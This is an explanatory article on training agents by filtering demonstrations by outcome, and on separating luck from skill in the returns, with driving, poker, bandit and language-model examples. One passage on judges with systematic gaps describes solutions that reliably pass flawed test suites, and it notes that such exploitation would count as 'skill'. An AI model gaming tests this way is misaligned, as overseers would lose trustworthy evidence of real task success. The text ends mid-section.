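# Outcome-based filtering of demonstrations and the confusion of luck with skill

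## Learning by copying what ended well

Outcome-based filtering trains an artificial agent on records of past attempts at a task. Developers collect many attempts, keep the ones that ended well (the car did not crash, the answer was correct, the program passed its tests) and train a model to imitate them. Robotics, driving research and the training of large language models all use versions of this technique. It saves work because judging how an attempt ended is usually much easier than judging every decision along the way. But developers who look only at the ending can't tell whether an attempt succeeded through good decisions or luck.

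Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) show the problem with a small driving simulation in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. One car follows another on a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time, the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop just short of the 70-metre mark. The other half, it speeds up and stays fast. The car behind gets no advance sign of which will happen. It earns reward for the distance it covers and loses 100 points if it crashes. The training data came from a range of controllers, some aggressive enough to hit the leading car.

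Suppose an aggressive controller follows closely at speed and the leading car happens to accelerate. The attempt covers about as much road as any could, and it scores the same as if the manoeuvre had been safe. It therefore ranks among the best in the records, and a rule that keeps the best attempts will keep it.

Villaflor and colleagues trained a model on these records and set its target to the best score among them. That model crashed every time the leading car braked, succeeded in 50% of trials, and averaged a score of 28.5. A model that imitated all the records regardless of score never crashed and averaged 58.0.

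Real driving logs have a related bias even when no one deliberately filters them, because the risky moments they record nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the standard research datasets contain almost no collisions, partly because the people who record them resolve most conflicts before they escalate.

### The terms

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a driving policy might brake with probability 0.7 and hold speed with probability 0.3 when the gap is under ten metres. The behaviour policy, π₀, is the one that produced the recorded data. A **trajectory** is the full record of one attempt, with its situations, actions and rewards in order, and its **return** is the total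 reward. If a drive earns one point per metre and loses 100 for a crash, covering 80 metres safely gives a return of 80, and crashing after 60 metres gives a return of 60 − 100 = −40.

A trajectory becomes a demonstration when someone uses it as an example to imitate. **Behavioural cloning**, the simplest form of imitation, is supervised learning that predicts the recorded action from the situation. If the recorded drivers braked in seven of ten similar situations, the clone learns to brake about 70% of the time. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on learning policies from a fixed set of recorded trajectories without new trials, credits Pomerleau with first formalising the method and notes that the result depends fully on the quality of the data. In a toy case from *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the one trajectory to imitate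 includes a risky action twice but, by luck, never reaches a state with no exit. An agent that copies it faithfully takes the same risk and may not be as lucky.

The remaining terms are averages, which a second example from Villaflor and colleagues illustrates. An agent chooses once between two actions. The gamble returns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the steady action returns 6 or 4 with equal probability. The behaviour policy picks between them at random.

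- The **action value** Q(s,a) is the average return after action a in situation s, with the behaviour policy making any later choices. It is 0 for the gamble and 5 for the steady action.
- The **value** V(s) is the average return from the situation before the choice, here 2.5.
- The **advantage** is Q(s,a) − V(s), or how much better an action is than the policy's average action there. The gamble has an advantage of −2.5 and the steady action +2.5.

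The gamble is a poor action even when it returns 10, because its advantage is still −2.5. The difference between that outcome and the gamble's average outcome is, roughly, luck.

### The methods

An outcome filter is any rule that keeps or drops a whole trajectory according to how it ended. A success filter is an outcome filter that keeps every trajectory meeting some yes-or-no criterion. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls training on the kept trajectories "success conditioning" and summarizes it as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". Five methods use this idea, and they differ mostly in how they treat the less successful attempts.

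**Top-percent cloning** ranks the trajectories by return and clones only the best few percent. It discards everything below the cut-off, including any good decisions in attempts that ended badly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used it as a diagnostic and thought it unrealistic as a method, since finding the right percentage takes trial runs. It has since proved more practical than they expected. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, fixed the cut-off at 10%, or kept all successes where the reward only marks success or failure. On two simulated robot-arm tasks with low-quality data, cloning only the successes worked 89% of the time on average, compared with 45% for cloning everything. In the cube-lifting task, the filter kept only 244 of 1,500 trajectories. These figures are the best scores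 reached during training, so they overstate every method's performance somewhat, but the gap is large enough to explain why people filter.

**Rejection-sampling fine-tuning** is the language-model version. The model produces several answers to a question, a check discards the ones that fail, and the model (or a fresh copy) trains on the rest. Russo describes it as a core component of language-model training after the initial phase, and traces it through STaR, an early method for reasoning, to DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. For programming agents, the check is usually a test suite. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) names SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith as datasets that commonly select runs by whether they pass. Tencent's robotics team describes a more careful filter in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026). The team drew four candidate answers per question, checked the final answers, and then had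 a second model grade the reasoning. It also favoured questions on which the surviving answers agreed, to reduce the chance of keeping a lucky guess. About a million examples remained.

**Reward-weighted regression** imitates every trajectory but gives the better ones more weight. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) sets out an exponential form in which a trajectory with return Z has weight exp(Z/β), where β is a setting the developer chooses. A small β puts nearly all the weight on the trajectories with the highest returns, which is close to dropping the rest. A related method, advantage-weighted regression, uses the advantage in place of the return. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) lists it among the lower-risk ways to train robot models, since it needs no further live trials.

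**Expert iteration** uses search or selection to produce behaviour better than the current policy's, trains the policy to imitate it, and repeats the process from the new policy. Each round keeps the behaviour that passes its selection rule and discards the failures before the next round. Tencent's team found one round sufficient. It used a model already improved by reinforcement learning to generate answers, filtered them, and retrained from an earlier checkpoint on those it kept.

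**Return-conditioned models** train on every attempt, good or bad. Decision Transformer, the best-known example, learns to predict each action from the situation and the return collected over the rest of the attempt. An operator then requests a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with such returns in the data. The operator thus selects for good outcomes when using the model instead of when choosing its training data. This had little benefit in the comparison by Omori and colleagues, where plain filtered cloning scored slightly higher on both robot-arm tasks and on seven of nine locomotion datasets, with about half the parameters.

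The idea has had more success in robotics with a different label. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained the model in *π*0.6* (2025) to condition on estimated advantage, which Kumar and colleagues had already found more effective than conditioning on return. The robot folds laundry in real homes and makes espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the full training method more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved failures. *ExToken* (2026) notes that this kind of training can also use suboptimal trajectories. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, with the advantage label fixed to "true" whenever the robot acts.

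### One formula

These methods reshape the behaviour policy in the same way. Suppose the agent with the two actions chooses 1,000 times, taking each action about 500 times. A filter that keeps every positive return keeps the 250 gambles that returned 10 and all 500 steady actions. A policy cloned from those 750 examples gambles one time in three.

Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of surviving given an action into the chance of an action given survival, states this in general:

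$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s) \times \frac{P(\text{kept} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{kept} \mid s)}$$

The new probability of an action is its old probability, times the chance that a trajectory survives the filter after that action, divided by the chance that it survives from that situation at all. For the gamble this is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 1/3. The clone's average return rises from 2.5 to 3.33, so the filter has helped. Other cut-offs on the same data do something else:

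| Trajectories kept | Chance of being kept: gamble | Chance of being kept: steady | New probability of the gamble | Average return of the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Returns above 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Best half (10 and 6) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Best quarter (10 only) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gamble survives half the time under each of the three real filters. Only the steady action's survival rate changes, because that action never returns 10. The strictest filter therefore produces a policy that always takes the gamble, which is the worse action, and the middle filter has no effect on the policy.

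The formula appears under several names. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives it for return-conditioned models, replacing "kept" with "the return equals the requested one". *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates it for continuous returns. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) writes it as a ratio of counts, much like the 250 in 750 above.

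Weighting fits the same formula if the average weight replaces the chance of being kept. Russo explains why by rescaling the returns to run from 0 to 1, then keeping each trajectory with a probability equal to its rescaled return. In the example, this keeps 50% of the gambles and 75% of the steady actions on average, so the clone gambles with probability 0.4. Expert iteration by selection applies the formula again with the new policy as π₀, so a second pass of the positive-return filter would reduce the probability of gambling from one third to one fifth. The formula fits less well when the better behaviour comes from search, because search can find actions that the old policy would hardly ever have tried.

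This is the ideal case, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to match it. Even then, the first factor, π₀(a|s), keeps the result close to the behaviour policy. An action that the behaviour policy never took keeps zero probability, however good it is. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case that is nearly as bad. In a numerical version of it, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but the behaviour policy picks it only 10% of the time, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and is picked the other 90%. Out of every 100 attempts, each action produces 9 successes, so a policy cloned from the successes picks each action half the time.

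Luck enters through the second factor. P(kept | s,a) depends on everything that follows the action, including what the leading car does, the behaviour policy's later choices, and any mistakes in the check. Filtering raises an action's probability when its chance of being kept is above the average for that situation. This is the right test when the task either succeeds (a return of 1) or fails (a return of 0) and the filter keeps exactly the successes. Then P(kept | s,a) is Q(s,a) and P(kept | s) is V(s), so the actions that gain probability are the ones with positive advantage. Russo's proof that such a filter improves the policy builds on this. The match between being kept and having positive advantage fails with the best-quarter filter and with the car that aimed for the top score, because the highest returns went to actions that needed lucky circumstances.

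## What counts as luck and what counts as skill

Comparing average outcomes separates what an action contributes from what happens afterwards. Skill is the part of an outcome explained by the expected effect of the chosen actions, and luck is the rest. This distinction is easy to apply to a single choice, but harder when an attempt involves several choices or a judge who makes mistakes.

### One choice

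Suppose an agent in situation s makes one choice, a, and receives an outcome R. The variance of the outcomes (their average squared distance from the mean) splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]}_{\text{skill}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_{a}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s,a)\big]}_{\text{luck}}$$

The skill part is the variance of the expected result across actions, weighted by how often the behaviour policy takes each action. The luck part is the average variance in results among attempts with the same action. The **skill share** is the skill part divided by the sum of the two parts.

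For example, an agent might choose equally often between an action that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.5. Each action's expected result is 0.1 from that average, so the skill part of the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The luck part is the variance of outcomes after either action, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Skill therefore accounts for 0.01 of the total variance of 0.25, or 4%.

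The choice of action still matters. An agent that always took the better action would succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%, an improvement most developers would welcome. But when the skill share is low, a single outcome is weak evidence about which action the agent took. One success raises the probability that it took the better action from 50% to 60%.

A higher skill share doesn't guarantee a better filter either. In the earlier choice between a gamble (10 or −10) and a steady action (6 or 4), the skill part is 6.25 and the luck part is 50.5, so the skill share is 11%. Yet keeping the best quarter of those attempts selected only gambles, because outcomes have a variance of 100 after the gamble and only 1 after the steady action. In the 60/40 case, luck adds the same variance to both actions, so it makes them harder to tell apart but doesn't favour the worse one.

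The skill share also depends on the behaviour policy. If the agent took the 60% action 99 times in 100, the share would fall below 0.2%, although neither action's success rate had changed. Gilbert and Wells (2018) make the same point about players in *Ludometrics*: a game appears to depend more on luck when its players are about equally skilled.

*Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) measured a related effect in tabletop games. The study fixed the shuffles and dice with 200 random seeds and had computer players play 1,000 games on each seed, at five levels of strength. In nearly all of the tabletop games, the seed affected the result more as the players improved. Weak players often failed to take advantage of good cards.

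### Several choices in a row

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) begins with a lottery. A and B each buy a ticket with their favourite numbers, and only A wins the million-dollar prize. A's numbers led to the win, but they had the same expected prize as B's, so A's choice was no more skilful than B's. If each ticket has one chance in a million, both players start with an expected prize of $1. A then has $999,999 of good luck and B has $1 of bad luck.

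To handle longer attempts, Pan and Schölkopf treat nature as a second player. After the agent acts, nature's move is the next situation, drawn at random according to the world's probabilities. Nature's moves therefore have advantages too. This advantage, B, is the value of the situation that came up minus the average value of those that could have followed the agent's action.

The return then splits exactly. Pan and Schölkopf discount later rewards, but the derivation is easier to follow without the discount. Start with the reward at step t plus the change in value from that step to the next, then add and subtract the expected value of the next situation:

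$$r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = \underbrace{r_t + \operatorname{E}[V(s') \mid s_t,a_t] - V(s_t)}_{A(s_t,a_t)} + \underbrace{V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{E}[V(s') \mid s_t,a_t]}_{B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}$$

Now add up all the steps. On the left, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Nothing remains to collect after the end, so the final value is zero. That leaves the return G minus the starting value, which gives

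$$G = V(s_0) + \underbrace{\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{skill}} + \underbrace{\sum_t B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}_{\text{luck}}$$

This holds for every individual attempt. In a deterministic world nature has only one possible move each time, so every B is zero. (Pan and Schölkopf also build a learning method on the identity, called Off-policy Direct Advantage Estimation.) Applied to the gamble and the steady action, with the random payoff treated as nature's move, it gives:

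| Attempt | Starting value | Agent's advantage | Nature's advantage | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, wins | 2.5 | −2.5 | +10 | 10 |
| Steady, high payoff | 2.5 | +2.5 | +1 | 6 |
| Steady, low payoff | 2.5 | +2.5 | −1 | 4 |
| Gamble, loses | 2.5 | −2.5 | −10 | −10 |

Nature's advantages average zero after each action, so luck cancels out in a large unfiltered collection, but not among attempts picked for their high returns, such as the winning gambles in the top row.

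In a second example, a later move rescues a bad one. A driver has to cross a busy junction safely within a minute. Waiting for a bigger gap works 70% of the time. Pulling out at once works 90% of the time if the driver then accelerates firmly, but only 10% of the time if the driver hesitates. The driver makes both choices with equal probability for each option. Pulling out therefore works 50% of the time, and the starting value is 0.6.

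Suppose the driver pulls out, accelerates and gets across. The identity gives 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1. Pulling out was a mistake that subtracted 0.1, accelerating added 0.4, and the traffic added the last 0.1. Because the attempt succeeded, a success filter keeps all of it, including the mistake.

When the records come from the same policy that defines the values, the terms of the identity are uncorrelated and their variances add up. For this driver they come to:

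| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting or pulling out | 0.01 | 4% |
| Accelerating or hesitating | 0.08 | 33% |
| Traffic | 0.15 | 63% |

The 33% counts as skill when we judge the whole attempt, since accelerating is the better move, but not when we judge only the decision to pull out, because this driver might just as easily have hesitated. So when a filter is used to decide whether the clone should copy "pull out", the driver's later choice is part of the luck.

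### How games researchers divide the credit

Researchers who evaluate game-playing programs had a version of this identity much earlier. White and Bowling (2009), in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, write a player's winnings as skill plus luck plus the value of the player's position. Their skill term includes the moves of every player, so an opponent's blunder raises it, which is awkward for judging demonstrations. It makes more sense to count the actions of everyone except the agent being judged as luck, so that a following driver gets no credit for what the leading car does.

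In *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, Cloud and Laber (2020) split the variance in the results of whole games. They ask how much the average result would shift if the chance events were fixed and the players replayed the game many times. In 150,000 hands of poker against the program DeepStack, the cards typically explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in profit per hand.

Cloud and Laber attribute most of the other 98% to the players' own randomness and its interaction with the cards, so poker is not 98% skill. They illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors against a machine that picks at random. If the player also picks at random, their average result is zero against each of the machine's picks. The chance component is therefore zero, even though the machine's random pick seems to the player to settle every round.

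Pan and Schölkopf's identity avoids this by comparing each move, in order, with what was expected just before it. If the player commits first, their move has an advantage of zero and the machine's pick accounts for the whole result.

Gilbert and Wells instead measure skill by how much knowing who played helps to predict the result. They count everything else as luck, including changes in a player's form. Their measure works well for comparing sports, or chess with Go, but it is less useful for a filter, which has to choose between actions that may all come from one agent.

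### Four sources of undeserved success

An attempt can end better than its actions deserved for four different reasons.

**Chance events in the world** are nature's terms in the identity. The leading car speeds up instead of braking, or the right card arrives.

An easy starting situation raises V(s₀) before the agent acts. In the board game Catan, which has a random map and dice rolls every turn, Goodman and colleagues separated the effect of the starting map from that of the dice. Excluding the most extreme 5% of cases, the first player's win rate varied by 31 percentage points across maps and by 11 points across sequences of dice rolls.

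In duplicate bridge, different pairs play identical hands, so that no pair benefits from an easier start. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) point out in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* that this removes only the luck of the deal, and that in poker chance continues to affect the outcome afterwards. Filtering by outcome fills the data with easy starts. This doesn't favour one action over another within the same situation, but a model that can't tell easy situations from hard ones will learn whatever the agent happened to do more often in the easy ones.

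**The agent's own later random choices** matter a great deal for language models, which normally sample their output at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 real software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average try. From the ten runs, they estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% all five times. So on 37.4% of the problems, five tries would include both successes and failures. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small differences grew into different solution strategies.

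Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation due to random sampling of a model's answers from variation due to differences in difficulty between questions. In comparisons of two models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, random sampling typically contributed more than twice as much standard error as the choice of questions.

Corrections for luck can easily miss the luck in a player's own randomised choices. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) note in *AIVAT* that White and Bowling's method corrects for a favourable deal but not for a lucky move of this kind. AIVAT corrects for both when the player's strategy is known. In no-limit poker, it cut the number of hands needed for a statistical conclusion by more than a factor of ten.

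**Random error by the judge** lets the same bad attempt pass one time and fail another. A software test whose result depends on timing has this problem, and a language model that grades answers by sampling may have it too.

A judge can also be wrong in the same way every time. If a test suite never tries an empty input, a program that crashes on empty input will pass on every run. It passes because of a systematic gap in the tests, not luck. The definitions above would even count exploiting that gap as skill, because doing so reliably raises the recorded outcome.

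Repeating the attempt tells luck and gaps apart, provided the repetition redraws the right thing:

| Suspected cause of the success | What to repeat | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the world | The same actions, with new chance events | Success becomes less frequent |
| Easy start | The same policy, from new starting situations | Success becomes less frequent |
| Later random choices | The same early action, with new later choices | Success becomes less frequent |
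| Random judging error | The judging of the same finished attempt | The verdict varies |
| Systematic gap in the judge | The same flawed behaviour, with everything random redrawn | The flawed behaviour keeps passing |

If a judge wrongly passes a bad answer 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, the answer has a one in 100,000 chance of passing five times in a row. Repeating the test can therefore rule out luck, but it takes a better judge to tell a good answer from one that exploits a gap in the judge's checks, because both pass all five times.

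Telling skill from luck also takes many repetitions. With ten tries of each action, the 20-point difference between success rates of 60% and 40% is smaller than its standard error of about 22 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated a single coding task 52 times for each pairing it compared. That many pass-or-fail trials of each action would reduce the standard error to about 10 points, which is just about enough to separate the two.

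Similar scores across repeated runs can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scorer that gave quite different runs the same score, so the close agreement between repeats reflected the stability of the scorer rather than of the agent.

### A correct guess and a good bet that loses

Gilbert and Wells discuss a game called Guess the Digit of Pi. One player names an eight-digit number, and the other has ten seconds to say which digit of π is at that position. Almost nobody can work it out in time, so the second player guesses and is right about one time in ten.

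A correct guess of a digit of π looks like pure luck, but a careless use of the identity would count it as pure skill. The digits are fixed, so no chance event in the environment affects the outcome. If the situation is defined as this exact question and the correct digit is 7, answering "7" always succeeds, and its advantage is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

We can resolve this by judging the action across all the questions that the player can't tell apart. Over that group, "7" is right about a tenth of the time, like any other digit, so its advantage is zero. The repetition test gives the same result, as long as it repeats the guessing and not just the answer "7". Language models that answer fixed mathematics questions raise the same problem, and later evidence shows how often they reach right answers by luck. Training on a lucky answer may teach the model the right answer to that one question while also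 reinforcing a bad way of answering others.

A good decision can also end badly. Zinkevich and colleagues describe a poker hand in which Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. Alice bets strongly, as she should, but two more sixes appear among the shared cards and Bob wins a substantial pot. A filter that selects demonstrations by winnings would keep Bob's play and discard Alice's, even though Zinkevich and colleagues judge that she outplayed him, partly because her caution in the last round of betting saved her money.

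Luck can hide skill even over thousands of hands. The poker program Pluribus finished a 10,000-hand experiment against human professionals with an overall loss. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) recounts that a correction for luck nevertheless showed it to be superhuman.

### Whose next moves, and whose information

Every term in the identity uses V, and V assumes that some particular policy takes over from each situation. Change that policy and the same action can switch from a mistake to a good move. At the junction, pulling out has an advantage of −0.1 for the driver who hesitates half the time. For a driver who always accelerates after pulling out, it succeeds 90% of the time against 70% for waiting, and its advantage becomes +0.1. (Both drivers still choose at random whether to wait.)

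This matters for filtering because training changes the policy. Far more of the successful attempts involve accelerating than hesitating, so a clone that copies them will accelerate 90% of the time. Pulling out would then succeed 82% of the time and be a better choice than waiting. But the filter selected attempts by outcomes that depended on the original driver's habits, so the clone pulls out less often than that driver did.

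The value function V is also an estimate, and a bad estimate can assign credit almost arbitrarily. Kim and Sandholm showed this on the Pluribus hands by fitting V after seeing the results. One version made every player a huge winner, which is impossible when one player's gain is another's loss. With other versions, they could "prove" that any given player was winning, or that the same player was losing. They conclude that V must be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

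Whether a result counts as luck or skill also depends on what the agent could know. Some poker players review a hand by asking what they should have done if they had seen the other cards. Zinkevich and colleagues object that this standard is biased, since anyone would do better with the opponent's cards face up. Bob would have folded at the start if he had seen Alice's jacks, but his call was reasonable given what he could see. Hidden cards can also make a poor decision look good. Goodman and colleagues explain that a weaker poker program may bet too strongly on a middling hand and win more often than a stronger program on one particular hidden deal, even though it does worse across all the deals that were possible.

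In the car-following simulation, staying close at speed looks like an excellent decision if the description of the situation includes the leading car's upcoming acceleration. A fair value for that decision has to average over the cases where the car accelerates and the cases where it doesn't, so the success that looked like skill counts as luck.

The model in training may have less information than the agent it copies. Suppose a human driver pulls out because another driver waves, and the recording doesn't capture the wave. The human made a sound decision, but a model that learns from the recording to pull out without that signal would be relying on luck.

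## What one pass of a success filter selects

Russo proves that, given unlimited data and a perfect fit, keeping exactly the successes can't make a policy worse, however many steps the task has. Luck can shrink the improvement almost to nothing, though. A task with only one choice shows why.

### One choice

In a yes-or-no task, V is the behaviour policy's success rate and Q(a) is the success rate after action a. The clone takes each action with probability π₀(a) × Q(a) / V. Averaging Q with these new probabilities gives the clone's success rate:

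$$V_{\text{new}} = \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)}{V}\,Q(a) = \frac{\operatorname{E}[Q^2]}{V} = \frac{V^2 + \operatorname{Var}(Q)}{V} = V + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{V}$$

The third step works because V is the average of Q, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. A variance is never negative, so the success rate never falls.

Outcomes that succeed at rate V have a total variance of V(1 − V). The skill share is therefore Var(Q) divided by V(1 − V), and the gain becomes

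$$V_{\text{new}} - V = \text{skill share} \times (1 - V)$$

Since 1 − V is the failure rate, one pass removes a fraction of the failures equal to the skill share. When the choice is between an action that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time, the skill share is 4% and half the attempts fail, so the success rate rises by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. Counting attempts gives the same answer. Of 1,000 attempts, 300 succeed after the better action and 200 after the worse one. The clone therefore takes the better action 60% of the time and succeeds in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of its attempts, up from 50%.

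If a coin toss decides half of all attempts, whatever the agent does, the two success rates become 55% and 45%. The clone then takes the better action only 55% of the time, and the gain falls from two percentage points to half a point. If chance decided more of the attempts, the gain would move closer to zero, but the better action would still be over-represented among the successes as long as luck affected all actions equally.

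The dilution can be severe. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a problem with a single choice between two options, called arms. One arm succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the behaviour policy picks between them at random. After filtering, the clone picks the better arm 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better arm would raise it to 50.5%, so filtering achieves 1% of the possible improvement.

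A developer could get a much better policy from the same records by choosing the arm with more successes. With 20,000 pulls of each arm, that is the better arm about 98% of the time. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, note that picking the best action solves such a problem in one step when the success rates are known. They still see the filter's slowness as a possible strength, because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour. That caution has little value here, since always choosing the wrong arm would lower the success rate by only half a percentage point.

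The skill share alone doesn't determine how much of the gap a filter closes:

| Success rates of the two actions | Skill share | Success rate before | After one pass | Best possible | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 50% | 52% | 60% | 20% |
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 50% | 50.5% | 55% | 10% |
| 50.5% and 49.5% | 0.01% | 50% | 50.005% | 50.5% | 1% |
| 90% and 80% | 2% | 85% | 85.3% | 90% | 6% |
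| 20% and 10% | 2% | 15% | 16.7% | 20% | 33% |

The last two rows have the same skill share and the same ten-point difference between actions, yet the filter works far better when success is rare. The filter multiplies an action's probability by Q/V. Since Q can't exceed 1, that probability can grow by at most a factor of 1/V. At an 85% success rate the limit is 1.18, so a developer learns little about such a policy by keeping only its successes.

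### Several choices

In a longer task, the same update happens in every situation. Russo writes it with the advantage:

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

Here π₊ is the policy that a perfect clone of the successes would follow. An action that is 20% more successful than average becomes 20% more likely. From this Russo derives an identity that holds in every situation:

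$$\underbrace{\frac{\operatorname{E}_{a \sim \pi_+}[A(s,a)]}{V(s)}}_{\text{relative improvement}} = \underbrace{\chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0)}_{\text{policy change}} = \underbrace{\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q}{V(s)}\right)^2}_{\text{action-influence}}$$

Relative improvement is the gain in success rate from using the clone's action probabilities for this one choice and then returning to the old policy, divided by the old success rate. Policy change is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average under the old policy of (new probability / old probability − 1)² for each action. Action-influence is the squared coefficient of variation of Q, which measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success.

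In the 60/40 example, the ratios of new to old probability are 1.2 and 0.8. Each differs from 1 by 0.2, so the policy change is 0.2², or 0.04. The relative improvement is 0.02/0.5, also 0.04. In Russo's bandit, all three quantities equal 0.0001.

Using the new probabilities at later choices too cannot lower the success rate, so the clone's success rate from any situation s is at least V(s) × (1 + the action-influence at s). Brun and Sun extend the no-loss result to tasks that give rewards along the way. Their update multiplies each action's probability by Q/V, but the new probabilities no longer come from conditioning on a yes-or-no success.

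The junction driver chooses at random and gets across 60% of the time. A perfect clone of the driver's successes gets across 75% of the time. About 13 points of that 15-point gain come from accelerating more often and the other 2 from waiting more often, according to Russo's exact formula. The action-influence is 0.64 at the decision to accelerate. It is only 0.028 at the decision to pull out, because waiting and pulling out have similar success rates for this driver.

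The one-choice formula gives the same total. Skill accounts for 37.5% of this driver's variance, and 37.5% of the 40% failure rate is 15 percentage points. The formula still holds whenever luck has no effect on which choices come up, as in this example, where traffic matters only at the end.

The clone learned the old driver's hesitation and pulls out only 42% of the time, which slightly lowers its success rate. If it had learned to accelerate but still pulled out half the time, it would have succeeded 76% of the time.

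### The built-in limit on change

Many reinforcement-learning methods use a trust region, a limit on how far a new policy may move from the old one in a single update, because predictions from old records become unreliable once the agent behaves very differently. Russo proved that the success filter solves a trust-region problem, even though the developer never writes one down. It finds the policy with the largest predicted improvement within a certain chi-squared distance of the old policy, averaged over the situations in the successful records.

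How far the policy moves depends on how much actions affect success in the data. It can move a long way when the effect is large, but in the bandit, where actions make almost no difference, it hardly moves.

Chi-squared distance also makes the limit lopsided, because it heavily penalizes raising the probability of rare actions but allows a policy to drop common ones. Suppose the old policy takes an action once in 10,000 attempts. Under a chi-squared limit of 1, a new policy could take that action about 1% of the time. If the same limit applied to Kullback–Leibler divergence, which several related methods use, the figure would be about 16%. Filtering will therefore be slow to make an excellent but rare action common, unless success itself is also rare.

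Training on successes alone has another source of stability. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, points out that removing the failures gives the training objective an upper limit. An objective that pushes the model away from failed attempts has no such limit, and training on it can ruin the model.

### Situations reached by good fortune

A success filter overrepresents easy starts in the training records. Suppose a driver meets light traffic on half of all drives and heavy traffic on the rest, and succeeds 90% of the time in light traffic and 30% in heavy traffic. Out of 100 drives, the filter keeps 45 in light traffic and 15 in heavy traffic. Heavy-traffic drives therefore make up a quarter of the training records, but the clone will meet heavy traffic on half its drives.

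By Russo's general rule, a situation's frequency among the successes is its ordinary frequency multiplied by V(s), the probability of success from that situation, and divided by the overall success rate. The filter selects for both good actions and good luck, but the cloned policy can copy only the actions.

A perfect clone loses nothing from this imbalance. A real model has limited data and capacity, and it makes most of its errors where it has seen the fewest examples. Russo bounds the damage as follows:

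$$\big|\text{success rate of the model} - \text{success rate of } \pi_+\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{M\,\Delta}{2}}$$

Δ is the model's excess loss, or how much worse it predicts the actions in successful records than π₊ would. M compares the situations the clone will meet with those in its training data. It is the largest value, over all situations, of

$$\frac{\text{how often } \pi_+ \text{ reaches the situation}}{\text{how often it appears in successful records}}$$

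(Russo's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof works only with the form used here.) Heavy traffic has a ratio of 0.5/0.25, so M is 2 in the example. If heavy traffic almost never ended in success, M would be very large, and a low training loss would guarantee very little.

Even when M is 1, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the fit is very close. In the 60/40 example, the excess loss would have to fall below 0.0008. The untrained behaviour policy already has an excess loss of only 0.020, and at that level the bound allows its success rate to differ from the perfect clone's by 10 points, when the true difference is 2. A training loss can therefore look small even when the policy has not improved.

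Return-conditioned models have a related problem. Some researchers have tried replacing the requested return with a learned summary of the whole trajectory, but *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) argues that the summary can still include chance events that the policy can't reliably reproduce. For example, the summary of a successful drive may include light traffic, which the policy can't control.

### Why text generation is different

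In text generation, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the model's choices alone determine each intermediate point in a successful answer. A clone that copies those choices in the right proportions will reach the same points equally often, so M equals 1.

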